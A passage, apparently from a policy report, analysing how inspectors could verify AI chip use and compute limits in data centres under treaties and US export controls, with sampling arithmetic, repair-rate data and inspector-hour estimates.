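A visit also covers only the places the inspectors enter. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, partly because it relied heavily on inspections of individual facilities. It later began to consider everything it knew about a state. The same problem could be severe for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has identified facilities housing only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch's search covered only large facilities, so a more thorough one would find more. Satellites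 can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but they may miss smaller ones, which inspectors wouldn't find by examining the declared building more carefully.

Inspectors are also poor at checking firmware and past computation. A rack that finished a forbidden training run yesterday looks like any other rack today. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose that inspectors read chips' activity logs and the records of large training runs, but warn that a prover could falsify the logs or hide hardware.

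Shavit proposes firmware that occasionally records a hash of the model weights in a chip's memory. An inspector could later read the hashes and ask the prover to account for them. The prover might run the chip without this firmware for months and install it just before the visit. The inspector would then find the right version but a suspiciously short log. To prevent this, chips may have to attest remotely, well before the inspection, that they have installed the firmware. During the visit, the inspector then checks whether anyone has tampered with the hardware that produced those reports.

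### Three ways to look at a chip

The verifier doesn't always have to send people to the data centre. The prover can bring selected chips to a neutral site, or the verifier can inspect the building by live video. These methods provide different evidence about the prover's claims:

| Claim | Inspectors on site | Chips at a neutral site | Live video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Labels and attestation | Labels, attestation and laboratory tests | Labels, with attestation over the network |
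| Firmware | Attestation | Attestation | Attestation over the network |
| Number | Count of racks and trays | Only that the requested chips exist | Count of what the camera shows |
| Connections | Traced cables | None | Cables the camera shows |
| Location | Direct observation | Indirect, if the delivery deadline is short | Depends on trusting the camera's position |
| No undeclared chips | Good for the rooms searched | None | Weak |

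Shavit expects a neutral site to appeal to provers who don't want inspectors in their data centres. Accelerators usually sit in servers that staff can easily remove, and staff can take out the storage drives before shipping a server. Sending an inspector may be cheaper than shipping the hardware when many of the selected chips are in one building. In a Vera Rubin rack, the natural unit to send would be a compute tray, so testing one GPU would take three others and two CPUs out of service. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the regulator keep a reserve of chips to lend to owners while theirs are away.

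The verifier has to consider that the prover could swap serial numbers or substitute a replica before delivering the chip. The prover might worry that the chip will come back altered, and could insist on having its staff stay with the chip or on receiving a new one instead.

US export policy already requires some testing away from the user's site. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began case-by-case review of applications to sell China chips up to the level of NVIDIA's H200. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that a third party must test the product in the United States before export. The test confirms the product's performance but can't show where a chip goes afterwards.

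### Inspecting by video

Avellar and Grunewald describe two forms of video inspection. The first uses fixed cameras. The IAEA uses such cameras in tamper-indicating containers, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled ones at missile-engine test stands. In the second, a member of the data centre's staff carries a camera around and follows the auditor's directions.

Both forms of remote inspection begin with the same documents as an on-site visit. With fixed cameras, the company connects on the agreed day through a secure, end-to-end encrypted platform that the auditor controls. Each camera marks its footage with the time and its position, and is identified by a cryptographic certificate in its hardware. Every camera should be in view of at least one other, so that anyone who blocks or opens one appears on another's footage. The auditor then saves the evidence and writes a report,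 as after an on-site visit.

In a video walkthrough, staff show the outside of the building, the server rooms, rack labels and serial numbers, and share screens from the systems that manage the equipment. The auditor tells them where to go and which racks to open, and may have them hold up a code to show that the video is live. Afterwards the auditor compares the video with the inventory and export records.

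Avellar and Grunewald concede that both forms are less robust than in-person visits, rating them medium in effectiveness and on-site inspection high. Video is easier to stage than a visit, and software might replace the live feed with a synthetic one that shows a compliant building. Signed timestamps and locations make forgery harder but don't rule it out. Suitable equipment is also hard to find, because the IAEA's cameras are not on sale. Avellar and Grunewald found one commercial camera with hardware certificates but couldn't confirm that it records its position or the time.

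They suggest adding laser scanners that create a virtual boundary around the equipment and detect movement across it. A prover would then have to defeat the scanners and the cameras at once. But a certificate proves only which camera made the recording, so a prover could still point an authentic camera at a row of dummy servers.

The auditor could combine video with attestation by having staff switch off the rack on camera and checking that its 72 chips stop responding. A determined prover could have an accomplice switch off the real rack in another city at the same time. To catch that, the auditor would need to locate the chips by signal delay before the test. Video therefore seems most useful for following up an earlier visit, when the auditor already knows what the rooms should look like.

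### How the United States checks exported chips

The US State Department already checks arms exports through its Blue Lantern programme before it issues a licence, before shipment and after delivery. AI chips are the responsibility of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

BIS can compare the serial numbers and quantities at a site with the licence applications and export filings. But according to Avellar and Grunewald, these records show everything shipped to a buyer over time, and the ordinary record-keeping rules don't require an up-to-date inventory. The validated end user programme for approved foreign data centres did require inventory logs and reports twice a year. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS abolished the programme in November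 2026, in the same rule that introduced new controls on renting out chips remotely.

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. An H100 has just under 16,000 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. BIS expects exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre's failure to provide enough information is a red flag that the exporter must resolve before proceeding. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) goes further, saying the exporter would then be presumed to know of a prohibited use. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand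 and Brazil also need licences, but recipients with US headquarters only have to report monthly.

These requirements give an investigator more records to examine, but records alone wouldn't have exposed the dummy servers in the Super Micro case. Someone has to go and test the machines, and BIS has limited resources for that. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the whole bureau for fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still leave it somewhat short. They would reserve on-site inspections for high-risk exports and have accredited private auditors do some of the work, though no system for accrediting them exists yet.

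### How much a visitor would learn

Harack and colleagues are optimistic that data centres can admit inspectors safely. Inspectors walking through a data centre can see the building's layout, the hardware and its connections, which is what they came to check. Human senses are very unlikely to reveal the models and data inside the machines.

The main precedent cited for on-site inspection is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate whole classes of missiles. States had verified earlier nuclear arms agreements from outside, without the other side's cooperation, but under the INF Treaty inspectors visited very sensitive sites. The two governments discussed the details at length, and signed a memorandum on how to carry out inspections as late as December 1989. The START treaty of 1991 had a 500-page verification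 protocol. New START later allowed 18 inspections a year, with tightly defined tasks such as counting the warheads on a missile.

The INF Treaty is good evidence that hostile states can agree to let each other's inspectors in. It is weaker evidence that a visit would be enough to verify how AI chips are used, since inspectors can count missiles by looking at them but can't tell what a chip has been computing by looking at it.

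The layout and inventory may also be secret. A military may not want a rival to know how many chips it has, and a company may regard its network design as a commercial advantage. If the chips share a site with weapons or an intelligence agency, inspectors could learn a great deal on the way to the server hall. Harack and colleagues therefore advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from such places, which is easy for a new building but expensive for an existing one. They also warn that a state could abuse challenge inspections to get into a site for unrelated reasons, so a treaty would have to limit where and when inspectors could demand them.

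The argument about human senses also does not apply when inspectors bring equipment. They need cameras and test devices, any of which might record more than it should, and an inspector could leave a tiny transmitter behind a rack. Miniaturisation also helps a dishonest prover, because a bridge between two groups of chips might fit inside what looks like an ordinary connector. Harack and colleagues say that building designs, tamper-evident packaging and monitoring must take such devices into account.

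Searching people at the door would help, but wouldn't reveal what is inside a legitimate instrument. The two sides could instead buy several identical sets of tools. The prover would pick one set at random for the inspection, and each side would take some of the others home to dismantle. The set used in the inspection would stay in the building afterwards, so no one could use it to carry secrets out.

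## How much to inspect, and when to return

Inspectors can't examine 100,000 chips closely on every visit, so they have to draw a sample. The sample size depends mostly on how many chips the prover would have to alter to gain anything by cheating.

### The chance of missing every altered chip

Suppose a building has N chips, the prover has altered m of them, and the inspectors draw n at random. There are C(N, n) possible samples, where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from N. Of these samples, C(N − m, n) contain only unaltered chips. If every sample is equally likely, the chance that the inspectors miss all the altered chips is

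P(miss) = C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

Suppose two of ten chips have been altered and inspectors choose three at random. Of the 120 possible samples, 56 contain no altered chip, so the inspectors would find nothing 47 per cent of the time.

For the declared building of 100,000 chips, a verifier who wants a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip needs these samples:

| Altered chips | Sample if every inspection works | Sample if each inspection has an even chance of missing the tampering |
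|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 145 | about 290 |
| 1,000 | 298 | about 600 |
| 100 | 2,950 | about 5,900 |
| 10 | about 25,900 | about 51,800 |
| 1 | 95,000 | not achievable |

The verifier must therefore decide how small a violation is worth finding. Nuclear inspectors face the same choice. Krieger and Burr write in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the IAEA aims for a given probability of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defective items to yield a significant quantity of nuclear material. For AI chips, the equivalent might be the number needed for a forbidden training run. Inspectors could find tampering on the scale of DeepSeek's 2,048 chips by examining 145.

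The IAEA uses an approximation to the exact formula. A standard one in nuclear safeguards is

n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/m))

where β is the chance of a miss that the verifier will accept, here 0.05. If the building doubles in size and the prover still needs 1,000 altered chips, the sample roughly doubles. If the prover has altered 1 per cent of the chips, about 298 are enough in either building.

The table's last column assumes that each inspection succeeds or fails independently. This assumption is more realistic when inspectors miss tampering because they are tired than when the prover has hidden it cleverly. If the inspectors' tools can't detect a particular kind of tampering, they will miss it on the 600th chip just as they did on the first. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case had the right labels and serial numbers, so an inspector who checked only those could have checked every server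 and found nothing wrong. Sending a few chips from each sample to a laboratory would help more than drawing a larger sample.

Petrie and Aarne warn that the prover may also try to excuse altered chips from the sample by reporting them as lost. If a building has 1,000 altered chips, a sample of 298 contains about three of them on average. A prover that could excuse any three of the chips drawn would escape detection about 65 per cent of the time. Chips under repair should therefore stay on the list, and the prover should have to produce them whether or not they work.

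### Altered chips packed into a few racks

A thousand altered chips would fit into 14 of the building's 1,389 racks. If the inspectors draw whole racks and examine every chip in them, the formula applies with N = 1,389 and m = 14, and they need about 267 racks for 95 per cent confidence. That is 19,224 chips, almost 65 times as many as if they drew chips individually.

Sampling whole racks works well only if the prover spreads the altered chips out. With one altered chip in each of 1,000 racks, three racks would be enough, but the prover decides where the altered chips go. When inspectors sample individual chips from across the building, the arrangement makes no difference, because every chip has the same chance of selection. Inspectors also learn more from each chip this way. Chips in the same rack are likely to be all altered or all unaltered, so checking a second one adds little.

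This saves inspectors little walking, because a random sample of 298 chips would fall in about 268 different racks, almost exactly as many as they would visit otherwise. It does spare them from examining the other 71 chips in each rack. Some checks cover a whole rack at once, such as looking for an NVLink cable to the rack next door, and for those they still need to inspect 267 racks.

### Catching one chip from each training run

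Shavit applied similar arithmetic to training runs in 2023. A single weight hash logged by his proposed firmware is enough to expose a forbidden run, so the inspectors' sample needs to include only one chip from each large run. To hide the run, the prover would have to tamper with the chips that took part, and the inspectors would also check for tampering.

The firmware takes snapshots of the weights at random moments, because a prover who knew the schedule could load false weights just before a snapshot. Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days on average. A chip that works on a run for 30 days then has a 95 per cent chance of holding at least one snapshot.

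Let H be the number of arithmetic operations in the run, a the number that a chip can do in a day, T the length of the run in days and C the number of chips the prover owns. The run needs at least H/(aT) chips. Let q be the chance that a chip used in the run holds a snapshot. If the inspectors come once every T days, the sample that catches the run with probability p is

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − qH/(aTC))

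A run of about 10^25 operations would take a single H100 115,000 days, which is about as many chip-days as DeepSeek used for V3. To finish in 30 days, the prover would need about 3,800 of the 100,000 chips in the declared building. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the run, inspectors would have to examine 63 chips a month. Shavit gives the total as 771 a year. Detecting a run about a quarter of that size would take 2,980 inspections a year, while detecting one of 1.27 × 10^26 operations would take 60.

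He also estimated that, in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of 10^25 operations would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten's more recent figure of 20.2 million frontier chips would raise the number to about 470 inspectors, assuming the same average speed.

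The prover gains little by changing the size of the cluster. If it uses half the chips for twice as long, each inspection is half as likely to hit a chip from the run, but the inspectors have twice as many chances. Shavit calculates that stretching a run lowers the probability of detection by less than 5 per cent, even if the run takes 100 times as long. Spreading the run over more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely. Several owners could still collude by each contributing a small fraction of their chips, so an international verifier would have to sample all the owners' chips as if they belonged to one prover.

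The stated odds apply only to runs at least twice as large as the legal limit. A snapshot from before a run reached the limit does not show that the run broke it, because the prover could have stopped the run at that point. A verifier can account for this by setting the detection threshold at half the limit, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

All this depends on logging firmware that was not available in 2023. Shavit acknowledged that many of the chips already sold lacked the necessary security features and that some might be impossible to upgrade. The firmware would also need to identify which part of memory held the weights, and to determine whether the chip was training a model or doing other work, such as simulating the climate. Until someone solved that problem, some chips would have to be exempt, and the scheme could verify only the rest.

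A snapshot also has to be matched with a training record. The prover would keep the data, settings and intermediate versions of each model, and a trusted cluster would rerun selected segments of the training to see whether they led to the recorded weights. Researchers have fooled an early method of this kind with false records. Shavit left finding a reliable method to future work.

Some of the technology has since improved. NVIDIA's GPUs can now attest to their firmware, though not to the weights they held in the past, and a separate guarantee processor could take over the logging. Baker and colleagues kept the idea of rerunning random segments, and would also check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips, from manufacture to destruction. In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about data-centre computation, but thought this would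 be possible after about five years of serious effort.

### Many altered chips or one hidden link

The effect of host distance is inferred from this arithmetic, and nobody has tested it in a real data centre. If the secure host is on the accelerator, a prover who wants to hide a large training run has to alter many chips. Inspectors can detect that kind of cheating with a small random sample, as the figure of 145 chips shows.

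If the host is at the edge of the building, the prover can leave the chips alone and add one unrecorded link. A single port of the kind in a Vera Rubin rack could carry a 500-gigabyte model out of the building in a few seconds. If such a link could be in any of 10,000 places, the inspectors would have to check 9,500 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

Even that is optimistic, because it assumes a complete list of places to check. Inspectors can sample chips from an inventory, but a secret cable would not appear on the cabling map. They would have to sample ports, ducts and sections of wall instead, and their list might omit the one the cable runs through. A verifier with a boundary host should therefore plan to search the whole boundary once and monitor it continuously, using random checks mainly to test whether the monitoring works.

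Some rules fall between these extremes. If chips may work only in groups of 128, then a run on 2,048 chips must join 16 groups, which takes at least 15 hidden bridges. With 15 bridges among 10,000 possible places, about 1,810 checks give 95 per cent confidence of finding at least one, which is a lot of work but far less than 9,500 checks.

Sampling favours on-chip hosts only when the prover has to tamper with chips one at a time. A flaw common to every chip might let the prover defeat all the on-chip hosts through software, and then a search for physical tampering would find nothing. Hosts at a boundary are few enough for inspectors to examine every one rather than a sample.

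### How often the hardware needs repair

Each repair gives the prover an innocent reason to open a rack, so the verifier needs to know how many repairs to expect. Operators mostly publish how often their training jobs stop, not how often they repair hardware.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training its Llama 3 language models, reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, of which 419 were unexpected. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78 per cent of the unexpected ones. The training job used 16,384 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). At the same rate per GPU, the declared building would have about 47 unexpected interruptions a day, 37 of them related to hardware.

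Newer figures from Meta give the same hardware share. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78 per cent of them due to hardware. With eight GPUs in a server, that would be about 29 interruptions a day in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. But Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of that size has a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day, so scaling these numbers up is uncertain.

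| Basis of the estimate | Events a day with 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|
| GPU replacements at 0.45 per cent a year | 1.2 |
| Hardware interruptions at the Llama 3 rate | 37 |
| Hardware interruptions at the rate of Meta's newer job | 22 |
| All failures, as Salpekar and colleagues estimate | 80 |

Most figures in the table overstate the number of repairs, because many failures need none. *Leto* (2026) cites a report from the Chinese technology company ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, restarting the training processes could resolve 73 per cent. At these rates, between 13 and 37 of the 47 unexpected interruptions a day would need a reset, a repair or a replacement. One bad server can also stop a job many times. In Meta's newer job, engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers.

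However, automation hides some of the physical work. The Llama 3 team needed significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days, but that figure counts problems with the job. A technician may still have to fix a server after software has moved its work elsewhere. Operators also take machines out of service because they are slow or as a precaution, so *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of a 504-GPU cluster, warns against treating each removal as a hardware defect.

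*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a hardware failure rate at IBM of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. At that rate, 16 to 41 of the declared building's 25,000 compute trays would fail each day, a higher repair load than the GPU replacement rate suggests. A verifier should probably plan for anything from a few repairs a day to a few dozen.

Which repairs matter to verification depends on where the host is. If it is on the accelerator's die, a technician who replaces the accelerator also removes the host, and the new chip has to join the register and pass attestation. If the host is on a network card, someone has to confirm after the replacement that it still serves the right accelerators. If it is at the edge of the building, most repairs inside don't affect it, but someone must check any work on the cables that cross the boundary. Only 5.3 per cent of the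 interruptions in Meta's newer job came from network switches or cables, and few of those cables would leave the building. A more distant host can therefore mean less work after repairs.

### When to go back

Ordinary inspections are feasible today, but Ansari cites a four-level scheme for auditing AI whose designers describe its highest levels as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". The top level combines short-notice visits, attestation, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring.

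Scheduled visits suit work that both sides have to prepare for, such as renewing seals, collecting recordings and correcting the rack map. But the prover can also use the notice to hide violations. For example, it could pause a forbidden run, restore the approved cabling and resume the run after the inspectors leave.

Random visits remove that opportunity, but they may have to be frequent. Suppose a violation lasts 56 days, as long as DeepSeek took to train V3, leaves no trace, and is obvious to any inspector who arrives while it is going on. The verifier then needs about 20 random visits a year for a 95 per cent chance that at least one falls within the 56 days. If the violation breaks a seal or leaves a snapshot, a single later visit may be enough, so lasting evidence can save far more travel than a better schedule.

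The verifier can also spread its sample over several visits. If the altered chips stay in place, twelve monthly samples of 25 chips provide about the same confidence over a year as one sample of 298. With 1,000 altered chips, the first visit would have a 22 per cent chance of finding at least one. The prover therefore risks detection from the first month, though the verifier has to wait all year to reach that level of confidence.

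Sampling chips by having them returned would be a heavier burden for one building than for a country. Avellar and Grunewald expect random return requests to add only a small fraction to the replacements data centres already make. The declared building replaces about 450 GPUs a year, so a yearly sample of 298 would increase replacements by about two-thirds. Their expectation holds if the regulator spreads its requests thinly over many owners, but the regulator would then learn much less about each one.

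A challenge visit starts from a suspicion, so inspectors should go to the suspected location rather than rely on a random draw. For export controls, Avellar and Grunewald suggest using signal delay as the routine check and sending inspectors when it shows an anomaly. A chip that arrives late or shows signs of tampering after a return request would also justify a visit. If the inspectors find nothing, they have cleared the suspected racks but learned little about the rest of the building, so they should also check a random sample while they are there.

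Inspectors can't return after every repair if there are dozens a day. The prover could instead photograph each repair, keep the parts it removed and record the old and new seal numbers. At 36 repairs a day, a building would have about 13,000 a year. If the prover used 100 of them as cover for tampering, inspectors would need to examine 383 repaired units for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 100. They should draw these units separately from the main sample, because tampering is more likely in a repaired tray than in one that nobody has opened.

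Inspectors should return if contact is lost for long enough that someone could have altered the hardware. The verifier should base the limit on lost contact on how long the quickest known attack takes, and the limit should be especially strict for a container at a secret location, which inspectors can't visit. For a data centre, cameras and seals that keep recording during the gap may show that nobody went near the racks. If the cameras and seals failed at the same time as the network, the inspectors should examine the affected area before anyone repairs it.

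### False alarms and how to respond

A building with no altered chips will also produce suspicious results. Suppose an inspection wrongly fails one unaltered chip in a hundred. A sample of 298 chips from that building would then produce about three failures, as many as expected from perfect inspections of a building with 1,000 altered chips. At that error rate, one failed inspection doesn't prove cheating. If each chip that fails is given an independent second test with the same error rate, the expected number that wrongly fail both falls to 0.03 per sample. But the second test may also clear some altered chips, so the verifier has to allow for that when setting the sample size.

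Ordinary faults can look like cheating on almost any of the monitors. ByteDance's systems detected 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 less obvious ones in three months on 9,600 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. Network links sometimes drop and recover repeatedly, which might look like someone unplugging a cable. *MCCL* (2026) cites evidence that slowdowns caused by congestion last 72 minutes on average, so a test that relies on quick replies could fail for an hour even though nobody is cheating.

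Reruns have the same problem. Some faulty chips return wrong results without any error message. In one case at Meta, 32 consecutive parameters in a 2-trillion-parameter model jumped to enormous values, and engineers had to trace the error back to the server responsible. Salpekar and colleagues report that investigations of numerical errors took from several hours to several days. A verifier who reran that work and got a different answer would have no quick way to tell whether the cause was a broken chip or a false record.

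The two sides therefore need to agree in advance on what happens after an alarm, with the prover granting more access at each step. A plausible sequence would begin with an automatic retest. If the chip failed again, the prover would have a fixed time to explain the failure, using repair records and equipment readings. Operators can often find the cause quickly. When Meta's engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, their diagnostic tool identified the right server 97.8 per cent of the time. The verifier shouldn't accept the output of the prover's own tool as proof, but inspectors can use it to decide where to look.

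If the explanation doesn't hold up, the verifier can ask to see the chip by video or have the prover send it to a neutral site. Next, the verifier would visit the rack at short notice and inspect a larger random sample from the rest of the building. The verifier should go straight to a visit if an alarm involves many chips, a broken seal and a gap in the recordings, because innocent faults seldom produce all three together.

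The verifier also has to watch for a prover that passes off tampering as faults, with an excuse for every broken seal. A limit on unexplained events would help, for instance a set number per 1,000 racks per month, based on a trial period when both sides had inspectors present. If events exceeded the limit, the verifier could inspect more often without accusing anyone.

Someone has to decide what to do when inspections can't settle a question. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let the treaty's executive council disable chips remotely if it couldn't verify compliance. This puts the risk of uncertainty on the prover, which gives it a strong reason to keep good records. But an honest state could lose the use of its chips because of a fault it couldn't explain, so states would probably insist on a second inspection before the council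 could act.

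## Adding up the effort for one data centre

How much time inspectors spend sampling chips, tracing cables and following up repairs depends on the position of the secure host. This section compares positions for the declared building, which has 100,000 accelerators in 1,389 racks. For each position, inspectors verify the same claim, that the declared chips run the declared configuration and exchange data only with one another.

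All the inspection times in this example are assumed for illustration. They cover one full on-site inspection, excluding travel and paperwork. The example also leaves out the price of the hosts.

### Three positions for the same claim

If each accelerator's package contains a host and the links between chips are encrypted, inspectors mostly need to check whether anyone has tampered with the chips or their hosts. They examine the random sample of 298 chips, which gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip if 1,000 have been altered. At an assumed 30 minutes per chip, this takes 149 hours. They don't need to trace cables, because an undeclared cable would carry only ciphertext.

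With the secure host on the NIC, inspectors examine the same number of chips and check that each NIC still serves the right accelerators. They must also rule out links that bypass the NIC, especially NVLink cables that leave the rack. One missed cable could invalidate the claim, so they search every rack. At an assumed hour per rack, the total is 1,538 hours.

A host at the edge of the building collects no evidence about what happens between the racks, so inspectors have to check that themselves. If they need two hours per rack to open trays, compare them with the rack map, have chips sign a nonce and trace cables, plus 200 hours for the walls, ducts and outgoing cables, the total is 2,978 hours. Ten inspectors working eight-hour days would need about 37 days, compared with about 19 days with hosts on the NICs and about two with hosts on the packages.

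| | Host on the package | Host on the NIC | Host at the building's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier must trust | The chip's designer and factory, and the key in each host | The card's maker, and the connection between card and accelerator | The gateway, the walls and whoever guards them |
| What the host's attestation covers | Chip identity, firmware and approved links | The card's firmware and the traffic through it | The gateway's firmware and the traffic leaving the building |
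| What people must check | A sample of chips for tampering | A sample of chips and cards, and every rack for bypass links | Every rack, and the whole boundary |
| What a repair triggers | The new chip joins the register and attests | Someone confirms that the card serves the right chips and that nothing bypasses it | Someone checks the opened rack again |
| Assumed hours | 149 | 1,538 | 2,978 |

### Changing the assumptions

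Doubling every time doubles every total and leaves the order alone. Changing the times separately is more informative.

The package position needs less time than the NIC position if a chip takes equally long to examine in both, because the NIC total includes the same sample plus the search of the racks. But a host buried in a package may be harder to examine than a card. If each of the 298 chips took more than about 5 hours 10 minutes, the package position would need more time than the NIC position does at 30 minutes per chip. At just under 10 hours per chip, which a laboratory could easily spend, it would also need more time than the edge position.

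The gap between the NIC and the edge is much less secure. If a is the time per rack with hosts on the NICs and b the time per rack with a host at the edge, then

NIC total = 149 + 1,389a

edge total = 200 + 1,389b

The edge needs fewer hours when a exceeds b by more than about two minutes. So the edge total is nearly twice the NIC total mainly because the example assumes two hours per rack instead of one. If the verifier trusts the GPUs' own signed reports and can skip some of the work inside each rack, b might fall to one hour. The edge would then need 1,589 hours, about the same as the NIC.

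Searching a sample of racks would shrink all the differences between the totals. If a violation needed hidden links at 14 racks to be useful, inspectors could search 267 racks and have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of those links. The totals would then be 149, 416 and 734 hours, in the same order as before.

The result is different for a verifier who worries about very small violations. To find one of only ten altered chips, inspectors would have to examine about 25,900, which takes 12,950 hours at 30 minutes each. The edge total stays at 2,978 hours, but it is lower only because it provides weaker evidence. Inspectors would have less than two minutes per chip and would probably miss ten well-disguised alterations.

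Spreading the chips over more buildings adds the most inspection time for the edge. Scher and Thiergart think a verifier may have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips. If the 100,000 chips were in 20 such buildings, inspectors could still draw one sample of 298 chips across all 20, so the package total would stay at 149 hours plus travel. The edge total would be 6,800 hours if each boundary took 200 hours to check, or 3,800 hours if a smaller building took only 50.

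The totals also leave out everything after the first visit. At 36 repairs a day, inspectors might examine 383 of the repaired units each year. With the same assumed times, these checks take 192 hours for hosts on the packages, 575 for hosts on the NICs and 766 for a host at the edge. The edge also needs continuous monitoring. One guard post staffed around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, almost three times as long as the whole initial search. Cameras could replace some of the guards' hours, but someone still has to review the recordings and respond to alarms.

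The verifier could avoid repairs by sealing each rack permanently, provided few enough parts fail. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare accelerators inside an enclosure so that the system keeps working after a few failures. They expect this to be easier in an NVL72, where switches connect all the GPUs, than in Google's grid of TPU accelerators, where one failed chip disrupts the routing. At the replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year, a rack would lose only 1.3 GPUs in four years. At IBM's hardware failure rate of 2 to 5 per cent a month, the rack's 18 compute trays would have between 17 and 43 failures over the same period. Permanent sealing is therefore realistic only if the lower rate applies to all the rack's parts.

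### Comparing the example with published estimates

Checking the inventory of a large nuclear facility can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days, according to an IAEA publication cited in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). For ten inspectors working eight hours a day, that is 560 to 1,120 hours in total. The package total is well below this range, the NIC total is somewhat above it, and the edge total is 2.7 times the upper end. Most of the 700 facilities under IAEA safeguards have such a check once a year, so states have accepted inspections on roughly this scale, though perhaps not quite as long as a full search of every rack.

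Baker also estimates how many chips inspectors would need to examine worldwide. He assumes that there are 2.5 billion chips, more than a hundred times the 20.2 million frontier chips in the recent count, and that a violation needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. For a 90 per cent chance of detection, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year. If each chip takes 30 minutes and each inspector works 2,000 hours a year, that would require about 15 to 145 inspectors.

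Thirty minutes may be too little. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector a year, or about two hours per chip, the package total rises to 596 hours and the NIC total to 1,985. Both are still below the edge total.

The 20.2 million frontier chips would fill 202 buildings like the declared one. Searching all of them once a year would take about 300 full-time inspectors with hosts at the edge, 155 with hosts on the NICs and 15 with hosts on the packages. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. Travel, repairs and smaller sites would raise the numbers needed, perhaps by several times. Even so, the option that needs the most inspectors looks affordable for governments that take the risk seriously, so saving inspectors' time is a fairly weak reason to wait years for better chips.

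For the prover, lost computing time may matter more than inspectors' hours. Baker assumes that examining one chip takes 100 chips out of use for a day, so a sample of 298 would use up 29,800 chip-days. Searching every rack for two hours with the power off would use up only about 8,300, so the prover might prefer the edge even though it gives the verifier more work. The result depends heavily on how quickly staff can restart a rack. If each examination stopped one rack of 72 chips for half an hour, the whole sample would use up about 450 chip-days.

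Baker also compares these losses with those from nuclear inspections. On his assumptions, chip inspections would cost 0.006 per cent of gross world product in lost operation, against 0.002 per cent for IAEA inspections of nuclear power. He warns that these are extremely rough approximations, but they suggest that sampling chips need not be far more disruptive than inspections states already accept.

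### Work that moves from the data centre to the factory

Inspectors spend only 149 hours in the building with hosts on the packages because other people have done a great deal of work elsewhere.

For designing the host, Petrie and Aarne estimate 2 to 10 person-years to adapt tamper-evident enclosures to accelerators, 2 to 4 to examine existing network cards and 10 to 40 to design an open guarantee processor. These total 14 to 54 person-years, or 28,000 to 108,000 hours at 2,000 hours a year. They give a separate estimate for software that checks what the chips compute, but the claim in the example doesn't require that software.

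Each inspection with hosts on the packages saves 2,829 hours compared with the edge. If the design takes F hours, the number of building inspections needed to recover them is

k = F / 2,829

This gives a break-even point of between 10 and 39 inspections. One building inspected once a year would take at least a decade to reach it, while a single round of inspections across 202 buildings would exceed it. The true break-even point is probably later, because the estimates are for a processor on a network card, and a host in the package would also need work from the accelerator's manufacturer. Designing an edge gateway also takes time, but probably far less.

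Next, someone has to confirm that the finished chips match the design. This estimate assumes that a laboratory needs 100 hours per chip. If the declared building needed its own set of tests, testing 14 chips would cancel the package position's time advantage over the NIC, and testing 29 would cancel its advantage over the edge. If the 202 buildings instead shared one set of tests on 298 chips from around the world, the total of 29,800 hours would come to about 148 per building, and the package position would still need much less time than the others.

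That calculation assumes the tests work. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its design files as an open research problem. If a rival state's engineers can't rule out a hidden flaw after 100 hours, they may not be able to after 10,000 either. Then the package position fails, however few hours inspectors would spend in the data centre.

The chips also have to get from the factory to the rack without anyone removing or altering the hosts. Wasil and colleagues propose visits to chip factories, where inspectors could review records and take samples midway through production to confirm that the chips contain the right mechanisms. Baker also proposes instruments on the chip-making machines, monitoring at the factory exits and video during transport. Few factories need covering, since TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each report fewer than 20 modern ones. But Baker's cost estimate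 assumes that verifiers can check production without interrupting it, and he says costs could otherwise be much higher.

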